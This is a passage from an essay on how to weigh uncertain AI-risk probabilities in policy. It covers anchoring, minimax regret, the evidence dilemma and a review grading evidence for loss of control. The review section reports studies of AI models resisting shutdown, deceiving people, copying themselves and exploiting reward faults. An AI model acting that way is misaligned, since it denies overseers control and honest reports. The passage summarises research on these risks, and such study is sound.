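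Writing an answer down made students far less likely to copy the group, and signing it made no clear difference. The effect was weaker when students wrote each answer on a pad and erased it immediately. Each of these conditions had only 11 to 13 students. The textbook chapter *Conformity and Obedience* describes Asch's main result as easy to replicate and says people conform less when they think the others won't hear their answers. Neither finding concerns commitment.

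Commitment helped these students because their first answers were right. The experiment didn't test what happens when the first answer is a guess and the group has good reasons to disagree. Someone who has publicly guessed that superintelligence is impossible may resist a good argument as firmly as these students resisted a bad one. The result does support having forecasters write down their own number before they see anyone else's. They are then less likely to copy the group, so the pooled forecast keeps more of what each of them knows.

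### Numbers as anchors and badges

A published number can influence people who have never taken a position themselves. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65, although the wheel obviously had nothing to do with Africa. Psychologists call this effect anchoring, and it was among those that held up best when dozens of laboratories repeated some well-known experiments in 2014.

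A forecasting tournament's median is a much more tempting anchor than a number from a wheel, because it contains some information. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor worry about the medians from the 2022 tournament. Reciprocal scoring rewards people for predicting each other's forecasts, so a number that everyone has seen is a natural place to start. If two forecasters whose own reasoning leads them to 1% and 21% both move halfway towards a published 3%, they will say 2% and 12%. Their disagreement will have halved, and a reader could easily mistake this for progress.

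People can also use a probability to show which group they belong to. Narayanan and Kapoor think that a high P(doom) has become a way for people who work on AI safety to show commitment to the cause, though this is an impression they haven't measured. People who dislike that cause could presumably use a very low number in the same way. Lina Khan, who then chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her P(doom) was only 15%, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider about a thousand times too high for an optimist. If others judge whose side someone is on by their number, that person may lose friends as well as pride by changing it. This may be one reason so few people changed their minds in the 2022 tournament.

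### The case for an early number

These dangers are a reason to state numbers carefully, but they don't show that people should keep quiet until the evidence is good. A person who says only that AI "could become dangerous" can claim to have been right whatever happens. Someone else might give a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2100 and say they would raise it to 20% if an AI system stole money to buy itself computing power. If that theft happens and they still say 10%, readers can ask why.

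There is also good evidence that people revise their probability estimates when they receive strong new evidence. McDiarmid (2021), in *Psychologists Substantially (But Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence*, asked 1,096 psychologists how likely certain published findings were to be real. A year or more later, after large groups of laboratories had repeated the studies, the same psychologists read the new results and answered again.

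Where the new results should have made them less confident, their average confidence fell from 63% to 28%. If they had fully trusted the replications, it should have fallen to about 5%, so they made about 60% of that change. They changed their minds slightly more than they had expected to. Those who had been most confident in a finding showed little sign of becoming more critical of the new study's methods after seeing its results. Among people who started out equally confident, those with a personal stake in the finding changed their minds only a little less than the others.

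This looks much better than the firefighter experiments, but the psychologists were in an easier position. They had given their numbers privately and without having to defend them. They may also have guessed that the study was about changing one's mind. A researcher who has published a 5% estimate and repeated it in interviews for years might behave differently.

An early number is safest when its author makes it easy to change by publishing it with a date, the evidence behind it and an event that would change it. Writing down the best reasons on the other side also helps. Siebert and Siebert describe an earlier experiment by Anderson in which people explained how either of two possible relationships could be true before they saw any evidence, and were then less likely to keep a belief after the evidence for it was withdrawn. It also helps to keep the number separate from a position, because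 an author can go from 17% to 25% without admitting a mistake, but someone who has announced that superintelligence will never exist can't change their view without retracting the claim.

### Rutherford's moonshine

A confident "no" can be just as premature as an excited prediction. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford, whose laboratory had split the atom the year before, said that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read a report of the speech and soon thought of a nuclear chain reaction. Enrico Fermi's team produced one in Chicago in December 1942.

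Rutherford had good evidence for part of what he said. His colleagues split atoms by firing particles at them, but nearly all the particles missed, and the process used far more energy than it released. This was an excellent reason to think that their method would never run a power station, but a much weaker reason to rule out other methods, especially as physicists had discovered the neutron only a year earlier and knew little about what it could do. Someone who gave atomic power a 2% chance within ten years would have taken the same evidence into account and still had a reason to watch for new methods.

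The story is often told against people who doubt superintelligence, but it is much weaker evidence than its tellers suggest. Rutherford's dismissal is famous because it was wrong. In 1989 two chemists announced that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature, and the physicists who dismissed the claim were right, but hardly anyone quotes them. If experts had confidently rejected 1,000 ideas and been right about 950, a collector of famous mistakes would still have 50 examples. Someone arguing for the opposite lesson could quote Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, who wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

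Hindsight also makes these mistakes look more foolish than they were. Once people know about chain reactions, they can explain why atomic power was possible, and Anderson and colleagues point to research suggesting that being able to explain an event makes it seem to have been likely all along. Rutherford's remark is good evidence that a leading expert can be badly wrong about the next ten years, but we can't learn from it how often this happens, and therefore how much to discount the next expert's "no".

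### Acting without a trusted probability

Someone can avoid taking a position for years, but a government often can't avoid a decision for that long. Suppose that a disaster would cost a country 100, in whatever units we like. A precaution costs 10 and would reduce the loss to 20. If the probability of the disaster is p, the expected loss is 100p without the precaution and 10 + 20p with it. The precaution is worth buying when

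100p > 10 + 20p, so p > 10/80 = 12.5%

The government doesn't need to know p exactly. It only needs to know which side of 12.5% it is on.

| Probability of disaster | Expected loss without the precaution | Expected loss with it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 11 |
| 12.5% | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 20% | 20 | 14 |
| 40% | 40 | 18 |
| 60% | 60 | 22 |

If the government's advisers have an imprecise credence of 20% to 60%, they can disagree about where in that range the probability lies and still recommend the precaution. If their range is 5% to 40%, it includes the break-even point of 12.5%, so expected loss alone can't determine whether to take the precaution.

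One rule for such cases is minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed. The regret of an option is how much worse it turns out than the best choice would have been. If the disaster comes, a government with the precaution loses 30 in total and one without it loses 100, so not buying it has a regret of 70. If the disaster doesn't come, buying the precaution has a regret of 10. The rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest, so the government should buy the precaution.

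That calculation left out the advisers' range. We can include it by comparing expected losses at each end. At 5%, buying the precaution is worse by 6, and at 40%, not buying it is worse by 22, so the rule again favours buying. With a range of 1% to 15%, the rule favours not buying, because buying would be worse by 9.2 at 1%, while not buying would be worse by only 2 at 15%.

Minimax regret depends on probabilities more than it seems to. In a choice between two options like this one, it always gives the same answer as using the midpoint of the range as an exact probability. The midpoint of 5% to 40% is 22.5%, above the 12.5% threshold for buying the precaution, and the midpoint of 1% to 15% is 8%, below it. Without any range, the rule gives the same answer as a probability of 50%, so a government following it would also buy a precaution against an alien invasion if the costs were the same.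 Someone still has to judge which dangers are plausible enough to consider and where their ranges end.

The rule has another odd feature, which matters for AI. Suppose that the government could also speed up the risky technology, gaining 80 if there is no disaster and losing 200 if there is. The three options then have these regrets:

| | Disaster | No disaster | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
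| Buy the precaution | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Do nothing | 70 | 80 | 80 |
| Speed up | 170 | 0 | 170 |

Minimax regret now favours doing nothing. Adding a third option changed the choice between the first two, even though the new option isn't chosen under the rule and the first two are no better or worse than before. A government that uses the rule should check whether the result depends on an option that nobody seriously intends to take.

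Expected value is also hard to use when the possible loss is very large. If the disaster would cost 1 million instead of 100, and the precaution still costs 10 and prevents 80% of the loss, the precaution is worth buying at any probability above 1 in 80,000. Nobody can tell whether the probability of an unprecedented disaster is above or below a figure like that. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the reasoning with Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. If human extinction counts as an almost infinite loss, almost any probability above zero seems to justify almost any policy, including policies that contradict each other.

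### Public reasons and the evidence dilemma

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a democratic government must be able to justify a restriction to the people it affects, as well as to itself. They think the state shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If it stops companies from releasing AI models for anyone to download, it has to explain why they should give up a real benefit, and a forecaster's estimate of 10% doesn't give them a reason they can examine. They therefore put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, but ask for less justification where the stakes are lower, as with preparing for job losses.

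They recommend policies that suit a wide range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The precaution in the example fails this test, since it wastes 10 if the disaster was never going to happen. It would pass if it also brought other benefits worth more than 10, as better defences against ordinary hackers might. A reader of their essay replies that the risk could also be high, so a policy should do some good in that case too. That is a fair demand, because a government that adopts only policies that are useful when the risk is 0% may be badly prepared if it is 30%, and it has to consider the interests of others besides the companies that want to release their models.

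Waiting for better reasons is risky too. The first International AI Safety Report, which a large group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio wrote for governments in 2025, describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act on limited evidence may adopt measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, AI may advance too suddenly for them to protect people in time.

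How serious the dilemma is depends on whether a clear warning would come in time. In the earlier example, suppose the government can wait and buy the precaution only after a warning, which comes before a disaster with probability q and never comes falsely. The expected loss from waiting is then

p × (30q + 100(1 − q))

With a 17% chance of disaster, buying now has an expected loss of 13.4. Waiting has an expected loss of 9.9 if q is 60% and 15.8 if q is 10%, so waiting is better when q is above about 30%. Two ministers who agree on the 17% can still disagree about waiting if one expects AI to fail in small ways first and the other thinks it might behave well until it is too powerful to stop.

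In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warn that demanding proof before regulating AI can also prevent people from finding that proof. AI companies hold much of the relevant evidence and can choose what to publish, and familiar harms are easier to study than new ones. The paper compares such demands to those of the tobacco industry, which for decades called for more research to delay regulation. It argues that early rules should produce evidence, for example by requiring companies to report incidents and let outsiders inspect their systems.

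This narrows the dispute with Narayanan and Kapoor considerably. Incident reports are useful even if the risk of extinction is zero, because they also reveal ordinary faults, and a government can justify them without mentioning anyone's P(doom). They also raise q, the chance that a warning comes in time. The disagreement remains over expensive restrictions, which may work only if a government imposes them before any of this evidence arrives.

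### Grading the evidence instead

A government that doesn't trust a probability could ask how good the evidence is. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) does this for the danger that developers can no longer predict or steer an AI system. The review covers 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to this danger. For each study, three of the researchers judged separately whether it measured what it was meant to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its result would hold outside the laboratory. They settled disagreements by majority vote and then graded each property.

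| Property | Studies | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Acting independently on complex goals | 3 | Weakly plausible |
| Copying itself to other computers | 2 | Speculative |
| Learning a different goal from the intended one | 1 | Weakly plausible |
| Persuading people | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Exploiting faults in how developers reward it | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Resisting being shut down | 2 | Weakly plausible |
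| Knowing what it is and what situation it is in | 6 | Weakly implausible |
| Deceiving people to reach a goal | 7 | Weakly plausible |

The overall grade for loss of control is "weakly plausible", which describes the quality and direction of the evidence and does not mean "unlikely". For example, one study found that AI models would act to avoid being shut down, but its scenarios gave them hardly any other way to achieve their goals. The study is evidence of resistance to shutdown, but it is hard to know what the same models would do in an ordinary office.

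Carlsmith multiplied his six credences and got 5%, but Uuk and colleagues refuse to combine their eight grades into one probability, because nobody has a tested model of how the properties work together. Readers of their table can still see which parts of the argument are supported by experiments and what is wrong with those experiments. They can also see judgements that a single number would hide. For example, the grade for an AI's knowledge of its own situation changes to "weakly plausible" if the researchers score the studies more generously, and to "highly implausible" if they score them more strictly.

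The method handles several weak studies badly, because seven can't raise a property's grade any higher than one can. Four independent studies, each with a result twice as likely if the property is real as if it isn't, would together favour it by 16 to 1. The studies of deception aren't independent, since most of them prompted or strongly guided the AI, so the true figure would be much lower, though still higher than for a single study. The grade doesn't reflect that difference. The grade "speculative" also covers both properties with hardly any evidence and properties whose studies contradict each other, as the two studies on copying do.

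A government that waited for the top grade might wait too long. The AI systems in these studies came out by mid-2025, and Uuk and colleagues already describe them as a generation behind the most capable ones. No study scored well on whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. For the most dangerous abilities, perhaps none ever will, because a fully realistic test of whether an AI can escape would involve letting it try. The lack of a top grade for such abilities is therefore due as much to the limits of safe experiments as to anything about AI.

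The grades can't replace p in the decision about the precaution, because a "weakly plausible" danger could have a probability above or below 12.5%. They are more useful for deciding what to find out next. Much like Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, Uuk and colleagues recommend more realistic tests, independent testers and incident reports. They also want regulators to expect less evidence for dangers with complicated causes, because these are harder to study than dangers with simple ones. Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably object that this lowers the standard for the claims that are hardest to check. The lower standard is much easier to defend for an incident-reporting rule, which costs little and can be repealed, than for a ban on releasing AI models.
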